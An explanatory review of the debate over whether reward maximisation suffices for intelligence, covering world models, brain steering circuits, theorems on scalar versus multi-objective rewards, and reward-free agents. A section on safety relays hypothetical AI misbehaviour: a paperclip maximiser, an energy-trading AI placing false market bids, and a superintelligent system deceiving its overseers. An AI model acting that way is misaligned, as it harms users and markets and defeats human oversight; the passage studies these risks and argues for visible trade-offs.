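In a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, LeCun argues that a single number carries little information, so a system that learns only from reward needs a vast number of trials. A world model can learn from everything the system observes. Most of the system would then learn by prediction, and reward would play "a relatively minor role". That is a fair description of how the system learns, but reward has a larger role in how it chooses actions, because it selects every action to lower a single cost, which is the same as raising a reward. Without the cost module, the system could predict a skid but would have no basis for choosing an action that avoids it.

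The configurator, a module that sets subgoals and prepares the other modules for each task, is the least developed part of the design. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part and doesn't specify how it would break a complex task into steps. He has continued to work on the world model. *Einstein World Models* (2026) lists two 2026 papers he co-wrote on the subject, one on learning a model from pixels and the other on learning one in terms of objects.

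### A learning brain and the circuits that steer it

Byrnes has developed his view into a theory of the whole brain. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and begins with almost no knowledge. The much smaller steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its wiring, and it produces innate reactions and the signals that train the rest of the brain. Marblestone, who has adopted the theory, uses it to argue that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering circuits reward different things, even though their learning machinery is much the same.

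But fixed circuits can't recognise anything that evolution never encountered. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel, Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed if LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly on the podcast. Evolution could not have prepared him for either, so a theory that includes fixed circuits has to explain how his brain connects LeCun and podcasts to shame.

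Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose an innate circuit makes a child flinch whenever something small and dark rushes towards her. One predictor learns to forecast the flinch from activity in her cortex. Her neurons for the concept of a spider are often active just before she flinches, so the predictor comes to rely on them. If someone later tells her there is a spider on her back, the predictor sets off the innate reaction even though she can't see the spider.

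This predictor learns from correct answers rather than from reward. Byrnes describes such predictors as using supervised learning in *Big picture of motivation*, another part of the series. Here the flinch is the correct answer. A predictor trained by reward might learn to ignore spiders, as Ned did, because flinching is unpleasant, whereas one trained by the flinch can improve only by anticipating the spider. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as laughing, crying and getting goosebumps. One of them forecasts how rewarding a thought will be, much like a value estimate.

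Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find support for the division in recent maps of the cells in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko explain that a general learning machine can grow by repeating the same units, whereas each innate reaction needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in these regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

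This fits the theory, but regions that control so many bodily functions would probably contain varied cells even if Thought Assessors didn't exist. Marblestone's evidence from fruit flies is more direct. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each sends its signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre, which suggests that the compartments learn from different signals. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is "very speculative" and that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects. He suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to training signals. They prefer simple ones, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have produced many specific ones for different brain areas and stages of development.

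### "It is still reinforcement learning"

Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with all these parts would still be doing reinforcement learning, just with a more sophisticated algorithm. Chen and Macosko make this reply easier to defend by describing the steering subsystem as the organism's reward function, comparable to the rule that gives AlphaZero +1 for a checkmate. On this view, the circuits for thirst and loneliness together make up a complicated reward, which the cortex learns to obtain.

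In the 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues allow for inborn knowledge and extra signals. They also write that an agent can maximise reward indirectly by dividing the task into subgoals, such as learning to represent what it observes, learning a model and planning. In a footnote they add that the agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal, and they cite the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with LeCun's world model, separate training for perception and the simulated bird's preference for novelty.

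The songbird's two rewards are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the paper gives each agent a single reward. A defender could say that the bird as a whole maximises something like its success with mates, and that the two signals are part of its learning algorithm. But if the algorithm can contain any number of other rewards, an engineer can learn very little from the hypothesis about how to build it. Byrnes does not object to a hypothesis that allows these additional rewards, but says he got a different impression from the paper and its title.

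The blogger tkukurin, who found the paper convincing, wrote in June 2021 that it really presents reward as "a necessary but insufficient condition" and that the title was probably chosen for publicity. On this reading, the paper relies on the agent's prior structure and its environment to explain intelligence.

Whether this reading is right depends on what reward is supposed to be enough for. Sutton told Hanson that it is enough for the problem, not for the solution. In other words, it is enough as a goal, but not necessarily as the training signal for every part of the agent. Byrnes and LeCun mostly argue that reward is not enough as a training signal, and one can agree with them while still accepting it as a goal. They also don't prove that reward is necessary. Both include it in their designs, but that doesn't rule out a design without it.

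### Three questions for any proposed extra

Critics have proposed many additions to reward, from world models to emotions. Three questions help to show what any of them would really add.

If a capable learner would acquire an ability from reward alone, that ability is a product of reward maximisation, as Silver and colleagues say of the squirrel's memory. Whether the learner would acquire it depends on how capable the learner is. A bird that could remember its last few visits might learn to search the corridors in turn from the reward for eating alone, but the bird in the simulation never did. Anyone who says that reward would or wouldn't produce an ability therefore needs to specify the learner's memory, its lifespan and the number of mistakes it can survive.

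A component proposed beside reward may need its own training signal, innate wiring, or both. LeCun's world model has its own training signal, the errors in its predictions. In Byrnes's theory, the fear of the word "spider" needs both, because a predictor learns from the flinch, and the flinch is innate. An experimenter could test whether an ability needs an extra signal by removing that signal from an artificial agent, leaving the reward in place, and seeing whether the ability still develops.

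Only some of the components that might be needed beside reward would change what the agent maximises. A better world model wouldn't, since a driver who can foresee a skid wants the same things as before and is better at getting them. A built-in pleasure in other people's joy would, because a robot that had it might run down its battery to cheer someone up. That robot might be no better at solving problems than one without the pleasure, but we couldn't explain its behaviour without referring to the pleasure.

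## The case that one number is not enough

Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues that intelligence serves to maximise reward, but they deny that the reward can be a single number, or scalar. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and get on with its neighbours, and these aims often conflict. Silver and colleagues answer that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues prefer a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective and lets the agent decide how to trade them off.

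The two groups also disagree about whether learning from one reward or from several is the more general problem. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, whose solutions don't usually carry over to other problems. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that works for lists of rewards also works for single rewards, but not the reverse. That is correct, but it matters only if some worthwhile goals need more than one reward.

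### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose an animal can spend its day in one of three places. The meadow offers 10 units of food and no water, the river 10 units of water and no food, and the marsh 4 units of each. A weighted sum multiplies the food by a weight w and the water by 1 − w and adds the results.

| Place | Food | Water | Weighted sum | Sum at w = 0.5 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
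| Meadow | 10 | 0 | 10w | 5 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 5 | 0 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the meadow or the river always scores at least 5. The marsh always scores 4, so it never scores highest under any weighting, even though an animal that needs both food and water every day could survive only there. If the marsh offered 6 of each, it would score highest under equal weights. Weighted sums therefore miss only the compromises that fall short of a blend of the extremes.

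The animal can choose the marsh if it combines food and water nonlinearly. If it scores each place by whichever resource is scarcer there, the marsh gets 4 and the others get 0. Multiplying food by water also works, giving the marsh 16 and the others 0.

The animal could instead toss a coin each morning to choose between the meadow and the river. On average it would get 5 of each, more than the marsh provides. This is the better plan for an animal that can store food and water, but it is useless for one that can't, because every day leaves the animal without something it needs. Anyone who uses a nonlinear rule therefore has to decide whether to apply it to each day or to the averages. The coin toss scores 0 if the rule is applied to each day and 5 if it is applied to the averages. A single reward can express the daily rule if the animal receives a reward each evening equal to the smaller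 of its two totals, but it can't express the rule about averages, because no single day's events determine an average.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a general version of this limit. Their theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. Suppose someone ranks every possible policy by its average returns on several objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. Outside trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the worst-served objective, meeting as many targets as possible, or giving one objective strict priority over another.

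The theorem sets a demanding standard for the reward, which must put all the policies in the right order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate show that if only one chosen policy has to come out best, there is always a Markov reward that achieves this, provided the policy takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. An engineer who wanted the animal to go to the marsh could just reward it for going there. Skalse and Abate want the whole ranking because a learner in a complicated world rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

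They find a similar limit for caution. Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A Markov reward generally can't make an agent cautious in this way about its total return.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences rather than a list of objectives. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions.

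| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. | A judge has no way to compare a gain in justice with a loss of mercy. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | A diner prefers soup to salad, salad to fish, and fish to soup. |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C. | A forager wants as much food as possible within a limit on average risk. |
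| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | An engineer accepts no extra chance of disaster, however large the benefit. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience. | A traveller wants to eat something different from yesterday's meal, whatever that was. |

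The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Anyone whose preferences meet them can be described as maximising the average of a single quantity, called utility. One could then define the reward at each step as the rise in utility, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The last condition removes that dependence. If an experience t comes before a history h, the utility of the whole is

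u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the experience and γ(t) is a discount factor, which may differ from one experience to another. The earlier experience adds a fixed amount and may make what follows matter less, but it can't turn a worse continuation into a better one.

Psychology experiments have shown that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues respond that a person's goal is different from the behaviour used to pursue it. Someone can pursue consistent goals inconsistently, so the experiments alone don't refute the reward hypothesis.

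Two years before this theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths Bob could take. For each kind of task, they found examples that she cannot convey.

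For example, suppose Bob goes back and forth between two rooms and switches on either a red or a blue light in each. Alice doesn't care which colour he uses where, as long as the rooms differ. Her reward can depend only on the room he is in and the colour he chooses there. Suppose she sets the rewards so that red-blue (red in the first room, blue in the second) and blue-red are each worth 10. Together these two policies use each colour once in each room, and so do red-red and blue-blue, so the two unacceptable policies must also total 20. At least one of them is therefore worth 10 or more, and Alice can't make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones.

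Alice's wish violates the last of the five conditions, because the better colour in one room depends on what Bob did in the other. Abel and colleagues also found less interesting cases that no reward can express, such as Alice caring what Bob would do in a room he never enters. Bowling and colleagues don't count such a wish as a goal, since it makes no difference to anything that happens. Rewards can express many other tasks, and Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

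### A limit on average risk

Engineers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of attack at or below 5 per cent. It can feed under a hedge, where it finds 4 units of food a day with no risk, or in an open field, where it finds 10 units a day but has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked.

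| Plan | Average food | Average risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hedge | 4 | 0% | Yes |
| Always the field | 10 | 10% | No |
| Toss a fair coin | 7 | 5% | Yes |

The coin toss is the best plan, because going to the field more often would break the limit and going less often would bring in less food. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both always choosing the field and always choosing the hedge, because its average reward lies halfway between theirs. Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty for each percentage point of risk. With a penalty below 0.6, the forager should always choose the field, and with one above 0.6 it should always choose the hedge. At exactly 0.6, both places and every mixture of them are worth 4, so the forager has no reason to limit its visits to the field to one day in two.

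With the same numbers, the forager also violates independence. If it has to choose one place for good, it prefers the hedge, because the field is over the risk limit. Suppose instead that a coin will send it to the hedge on heads and to a place of its choice on tails. If it chooses the field, it averages 7 units of food at 5 per cent risk, and if it chooses the hedge, it gets only 4, so it now prefers the field. Independence forbids this reversal, because the coin adds the same chance of going to the hedge to both options.

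The forager's goal may seem odd. Once the coin has come up tails, the forager faces a 10 per cent risk that day, and if it applied the limit to its present situation, it would turn back. The goal makes more sense for someone responsible for many cases at once. A company with a thousand delivery robots and a limit on total accidents might sensibly send half of them by the faster, more dangerous road.

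Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things do have goals like the forager's. They accept that a formula can combine many drives into a single reward, with weights that vary with the animal's state. But because too much heat or too little water is fatal, they think a drive works more like a minimum standard to meet than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within what it can survive, a goal that can violate independence.

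But a fatal limit doesn't by itself violate independence. A lethal temperature kills an animal whatever its average temperature was that week, and a reward with a large penalty for overheating can represent this. Independence fails only if the animal limits its average risk and would not accept slightly more, however much food it would gain. Experiments are needed to find out whether animals do this.

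Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared. Grass and grasshoppers persist in different ways, and there is no common scale for comparing how well they do it. This is a good reason not to think of evolution as progressing towards one best organism. It is a weaker objection to reward within a lifetime, because an animal never has to choose which species to be.

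### Putting safety first

Some people think that certain harms should never be traded for benefits. No finite penalty can express this rule, however large it is. If a disaster subtracts a million points, an extra one-in-ten-million chance of it lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.1, so the agent will accept that chance for a benefit of 1 point. A larger penalty only makes the risk that the agent will accept smaller.

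*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies the kind of reward that can express such a priority. It draws on a result by Melvin Hausner, who showed in 1954 that if one drops continuity but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, utility becomes a list of numbers. These lists are compared in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words, so a later number counts only when all the earlier ones are equal.

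Shakerinava and colleagues add an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank plans, the probability of staying safe and the ordinary reward. Ordinary reward decides only between plans that are equally safe, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a reward of a million ranks below one with a 0.9 per cent chance and a reward of 1.

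Lexicographic goals are easier to work with than limits on average risk. With the usual discounting, they always have a best policy that never chooses actions at random and is best from every starting point. In the forager's problem, the best policy may need random choices and may depend on the starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy. They conclude that much of the convenient mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't require expressing the goal as a single number.

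They acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a simple scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Almost everything also carries some small risk, so a robot that gave safety strict priority would never consider its other goals if it could always make itself slightly safer.

### Enlarging the state

Defenders of scalar reward have a good answer to many of these examples: let the agent's state include more of its past. If Bob remembers which light he used in the last room, Alice can reward him for choosing the other colour. An animal that keeps track of the day's food and water can receive a reward for the smaller total. In both cases the reward is still one number that depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues point out that the same change accounts for some kinds of caution, such as a gambler's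 wish to even out earlier gains and losses.

One way to do this is with a reward machine, which tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and changes the rewards accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but ordinary Markov rewards can't. Temporal logic, which describes tasks in statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the door", can express that ranking too. But when no chance is involved, it only sorts policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't give three policies three different ranks.

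Memory makes the learning problem larger. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and an agent that treats each combination as a separate state has far more to learn. Abel and colleagues gave this as a reason for studying Markov rewards. A good summary of the past can make the problem smaller, but someone has to design the summary or the agent has to learn it.

Three of the challenges to scalar reward remain even if the agent has unlimited memory. The forager's limit applies to the average over everything that might happen, and remembering what did happen doesn't reveal that average. Giving safety strict priority still requires two numbers, and a longer memory doesn't make justice comparable with mercy.

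*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the debate as one about notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. A reward function gets its meaning from the ranking of behaviour it produces, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen languages for expressing goals. They list constrained, lexicographic and "good enough" goals as more expressive than Markov reward. But Markov reward makes calculation easy, because an agent can work out the value of a long plan from the values of its parts.

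They also stress that people combine goals. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and also wants to avoid injury trains more gradually. Combining the behaviours that suit each goal doesn't always work. Suppose one rat veers left on its way to a big cheese to get a small blue one, and another veers right to get a small pink one. The average of their two routes goes straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. A rat that wanted all three would have to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. This is a reason for a mind to keep its goals separate, even when a single number could express each combination of them.

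### Four learners against one

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate rewards help an agent learn. Their simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step, and it had to bring all four levels to 5 and keep them there. It could see only the squares around it, and it had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

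One version of the animal had a single neural network and a single reward, which rose when the four levels taken together moved closer to their targets. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one level only. At every step, each small network estimated the value of moving in each direction, and the animal usually moved in the direction with the highest total across the four networks. The two versions had the same number of adjustable connections, and Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor to suit the single-reward version.

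The single-reward animal needed a long period of random movement at the start of its life to do well, while the four-reward animal did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when hunger drove the animal to a new part of the grid, the network for thirst learned what was there, so pursuing one need served as exploration for the others. The four-reward animal also settled at its targets sooner.

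Halfway through the simulated agents' lives, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The agent with four separate rewards kept its other three levels steady, while the single-reward agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) also reported further simulations in which agents with separate rewards coped better as the number of needs grew.

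The formula for the single reward may explain part of the failure. It measured the animal's overall need as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four gaps. When the other three levels are on target, closing a gap of 1 earns a reward of 1. But if one of those levels is stuck 15 units from its target, closing the same gap earns only about 0.002, so the animal has almost no incentive to look after its other needs. A single reward based on the sum of the squared gaps would not weaken that incentive.

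The experiment is good evidence that separate rewards can make learning faster and more robust. But it is not evidence that the goal was too complex for one number to capture, since Dulberg and colleagues judged both versions by a single number, their average distance from the targets. And although the four-reward animal kept its needs separate while it learned, it added its estimates together before it acted.

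### Would any ability be missing?

The theorems concern which goals a single reward can express, not which abilities an agent can learn from it. A forager with a single reward may be unable to settle on visiting the field exactly half the time, but it can still learn to find food, recognise predators and judge danger.

Vamplew and colleagues go through the abilities discussed in the 2021 paper, looking for any that a scalar reward may not explain. They accept that it can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it can lead agents to develop and use a language, but they doubt that it explains the subtler uses of human speech. For example, someone may want to persuade a friend while keeping the friend's trust. The researchers think a speaker is far more likely to learn this balance from several objectives than from one. But a far-sighted speaker with a single reward also has a reason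 to keep a friend's trust, because people who feel deceived stop helping.

The argument about social intelligence draws on a mathematical difference between games. Games in which each player has a single payoff always have an equilibrium if the players have finitely many moves and may randomise, but games in which each player has several payoffs may have none. This shows that dealing with others is harder when everyone has several objectives, but not that an agent with one objective would be bad at it.

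Their argument about generalisation is more persuasive. An agent that receives only a total doesn't learn what each objective contributed, so its stored values are out of date if its priorities change. An agent with a vector reward can keep separate forecasts of food and water for each place. When it becomes thirsty, it can give water more weight and set off for the river without learning anything new. Vamplew and colleagues call this multi-policy learning, because the agent learns about behaviour that would suit other priorities while it acts on its present ones.

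Even so, an agent with a scalar reward can know about more than its reward. An animal can see and taste water whether or not its reward has a separate entry for water. If it has learned a model of where water is, and its state includes its thirst, it can make a new plan when it becomes thirsty. A vector reward makes this flexibility easier to achieve but isn't required for it.

Vamplew and colleagues don't rule out that an artificial agent with one external reward could develop several internal ones, much as selection for reproduction produced animals with separate drives. They argue that designers who can provide several objectives directly should do so instead of waiting for the agent to develop them. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't refute the 2021 hypothesis, which is about what reward could produce in principle.

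### The argument from safety

Vamplew and colleagues also object that maximising a single reward would be dangerous, even if it could produce every human ability. They think Silver and colleagues' pebble collector closely resembles a well-known warning in AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource it can find. An agent that maximises one quantity without limit has no reason to spare anything else.

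They also imagine a more ordinary harm, caused by software that trades the electricity a household generates. Its main task is to keep the house comfortable and the bills low, and it might find that the best way to do this is to manipulate the market with false bids. The 2021 paper treats bluffing as a sign of social intelligence, but nobody would want it in this case.

"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" proposes that an AI system should learn a range of policies, each suited to a different balance between objectives such as speed, energy use and harm to people. Users would choose a policy, and after the system acted, an overseer would review the results and could switch policies, retrain the system or add an overlooked objective. Because the objectives stay separate, the system could report which one it had sacrificed and what would have happened under another balance, whereas an agent with a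 scalar reward can report only that its action had the highest expected total.

The system could also detect when it was unsure how to balance its objectives. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system should ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot is flying towards the machinery, the system has to act at once and report its decision afterwards for review.

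In a 2023 summary of their argument, Vamplew and colleagues put more weight on the objection that scalar rewards might produce general intelligence but fail to make it act in accordance with human values, which they consider much more important. Silver and Sutton's later proposal for a reward that changes with users' feedback partly meets this objection, since it also lets people correct the system. But it combines everything into one number before the agent learns from it, so it is harder to see which aims the agent has sacrificed for others.

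Separate objectives don't make a system safe by themselves. If the designers of the electricity trader forget to include honesty, adding a second objective for energy use won't stop it from lying. Listing the objectives also doesn't settle disagreements about how much weight each should have. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a system more intelligent than its overseers might deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow. They argue that oversight is still worth attempting, and that an overseer has a better chance with a system whose trade-offs are visible.

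## The case that reward is not necessary

Critics who propose several rewards, or other components in addition to reward, still design agents that seek reward. A few researchers argue that they have built agents that don't seek it. These agents are far simpler than a human mind, so they can't show that human-level intelligence is possible without reward. But they can show whether purposeful behaviour requires reward, and if it does, human-level intelligence surely does too.

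### Acting to make expectations come true

Most theories of behaviour separate what an agent predicts from what it wants. Active inference, which grew out of Friston's free-energy theory, treats goals as a kind of prediction. The agent expects certain sensations and acts to bring them about.

The surprise of a sensation is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gives it. An agent usually can't calculate surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy instead:

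F = surprise + D

D measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes are from the best beliefs its model allows. D is never negative, so surprise can't exceed F, and an agent that keeps F low also keeps surprise low. Perception lowers F by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the sensations.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) argue in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that an agent that avoids surprise would not stay in a dark room forever, even though little there would surprise it. It might go there to sleep, but it would eventually become dehydrated, which is a surprising state for an animal that expects to have enough water. This argument works only if the animal has the right expectations, because an animal that expected to be dehydrated would have no reason to leave.

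Friston and colleagues tested their theory on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park on a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The simulated driver got no reward for parking and couldn't use the engine during training. Instead, extra forces in the landscape carried the car to the parking place whenever something pushed it away, and over 16 short trials the driver learned to expect this motion. The researchers then removed the extra forces and let the driver use the engine. The car no longer moved as expected, so the driver accelerated to restore the expected motion. It backed up the far slope, climbed to the parking place and stayed there, even in a simulated wind.

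The driver reached a goal without estimating the value of anything. But the researchers had to search for forces that would carry the car where they wanted it, so they themselves did much of what an ordinary learner does with reward.

### A preference written as a probability

Later versions of active inference compare whole plans and represent what an agent wants as a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed at nightfall and 0.1 to being hungry. These numbers describe what the animal prefers, so they stay the same in a famine. The surprise of being fed is 0.11, and the surprise of being hungry is 2.30.

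| Chance of being fed under the plan | Average surprise | Mismatch with the preferred distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.51 |

*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) gives the usual formula for scoring a plan, which has two parts. The first uses the logarithm of the preferred probability as a utility, so the reward is −0.11 for being fed and −2.30 for being hungry. By this part alone, the animal should choose the plan that always feeds it. The second part gives credit for what the animal would learn from the outcome. If the animal can observe its condition perfectly, the two parts together measure the mismatch in the last column.

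The animal then prefers being hungry one night in ten to being fed every night. As with the forager's coin toss, no fixed pair of rewards could make that plan better than both of the others. This is a strange goal for an animal, and a designer can make the preference for food as strong as they like by moving the probability assigned to food closer to 1. Still, the example shows that active inference can rank plans in a way that ordinary reward can't.

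Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, conclude that the best policies in reinforcement learning correspond to prior beliefs about how the world will unfold. This lets us translate between the theories, but it doesn't explain where an agent gets beliefs that are so good for it. Friston and colleagues point to natural selection for animals and training for robots, the same sources reward theorists give for rewards.

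### Keeping many futures open

Babies babble and wave their arms even when they have nothing obvious to gain. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) start from this restlessness to build a theory of behaviour. According to their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as many different actions and reach as many different states as it can, now and in the future, and it eats only so that it can keep doing so.

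At each step, the agent gains

−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The weights α and β set how much it cares about variety in its actions and in their results. It maximises the discounted total.

With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among nine actions gains 2.2 per step on average, and one that always does the same thing gains nothing. A dead agent can do only one thing for ever, so it also gains nothing. This is enough to make the agent look after itself. An agent with energy for five more steps gains 11 if it wanders at random until it dies. If it walks straight to food instead, it gains nothing on the way, but a meal that fuels ten steps of wandering then brings 22, ignoring discounting.

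Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared such agents with reward seekers in several simulated worlds. They made the reward seekers act at random just often enough for both kinds to live equally long on average.

- In a building with four rooms and food in each, the occupancy agent explored every room and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source.
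- A mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The occupancy mouse teased the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.
- A cart had to keep a pole from falling over. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side as if dancing, whereas an agent rewarded for survival kept it nearly upright.
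- A four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any instruction to do so. A robot rewarded for survival spent long periods without going anywhere.

These agents avoid danger and pursue food although nobody rewarded them for either. But the designers decided what counted as death and which actions were available, and those choices shaped the behaviour. Kiefer argues that the agents' apparent purposes come from a survival constraint hidden in this setup.

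Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe one of their results as a basic form of altruism. An agent with a pet could open or close a fence, and as β rose it left the fence open more of the time, letting the pet roam. It did so because the pet's position was part of the agent's own state, and a roaming pet made that state less predictable. Unlike concern for the pet's welfare, this preference for unpredictable results can also draw an agent into a room where its movements have random effects.

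### Searching for novelty

Evolutionary computing usually scores each program in a population on how close it comes to a goal, then breeds new programs from the best. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) ignored the goal and bred the programs that behaved most unusually, a method they call novelty search.

Each of their programs was a small neural network that steered a robot through a maze for a fixed time. The ordinary fitness score was higher the closer the robot finished to the exit. The novelty score was the average distance between the robot's finishing point and the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. In a third condition, the researchers assigned fitness scores at random.

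| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends led towards the exit. A robot that drove into one scored better than a robot that began the long way round, so the search for closeness got stuck. The search for novelty soon ran out of new places to reach in the dead ends and moved on to other parts of the maze. Even on the medium maze, it needed only about a third as many trials as the search for closeness.

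Novelty search is limited in an open maze, where robots can leave and always end up somewhere new without learning to get through it. In the enclosed maze, the walls had guided the search by blocking most of the easy ways to do something new. The results also depend on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

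These experiments are strong evidence that rewarding progress towards a goal can be a bad way to reach it, but they don't show that a search can work without any score. Lehman and Stanley write that their method "explicitly maximizes novelty", and it breeds from high scorers as ordinary evolutionary computing does.

Hamidi and Deacon use novelty search as a model of biological adaptation, emphasising versions in which an organism only has to be good enough to survive. On their account, adaptation needs both this open-ended variety and the ordinary improvement of fitness. If they are right, optimisation is a large part of adaptation but not all of it.

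### Planning without a reward function

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that keeps itself alive without a reward signal. It chooses goals by how much they would increase its empowerment, which measures how many different results it can reliably bring about. An agent that can choose among eight distinct results has 3 bits of empowerment, and a dead agent has none. Food and water matter to the agent because they preserve its ability to act.

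Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the planning side of this idea. Their planner works with goals and constraints, and looks for the actions most likely to reach the goal without breaking a constraint. The best chance of success from state x is

κ(x) = max over a of [gc + (1 − g)c × average κ(x′)]

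Here g is the probability that action a meets the goal immediately, c is the probability that it breaks no constraint, and x′ is the next state. If a step across thin ice is safe with probability 0.9, and the chance of success from the far side is 0.8, the chance of success from the near side is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If several actions have the same chance of success, the planner takes the quickest.

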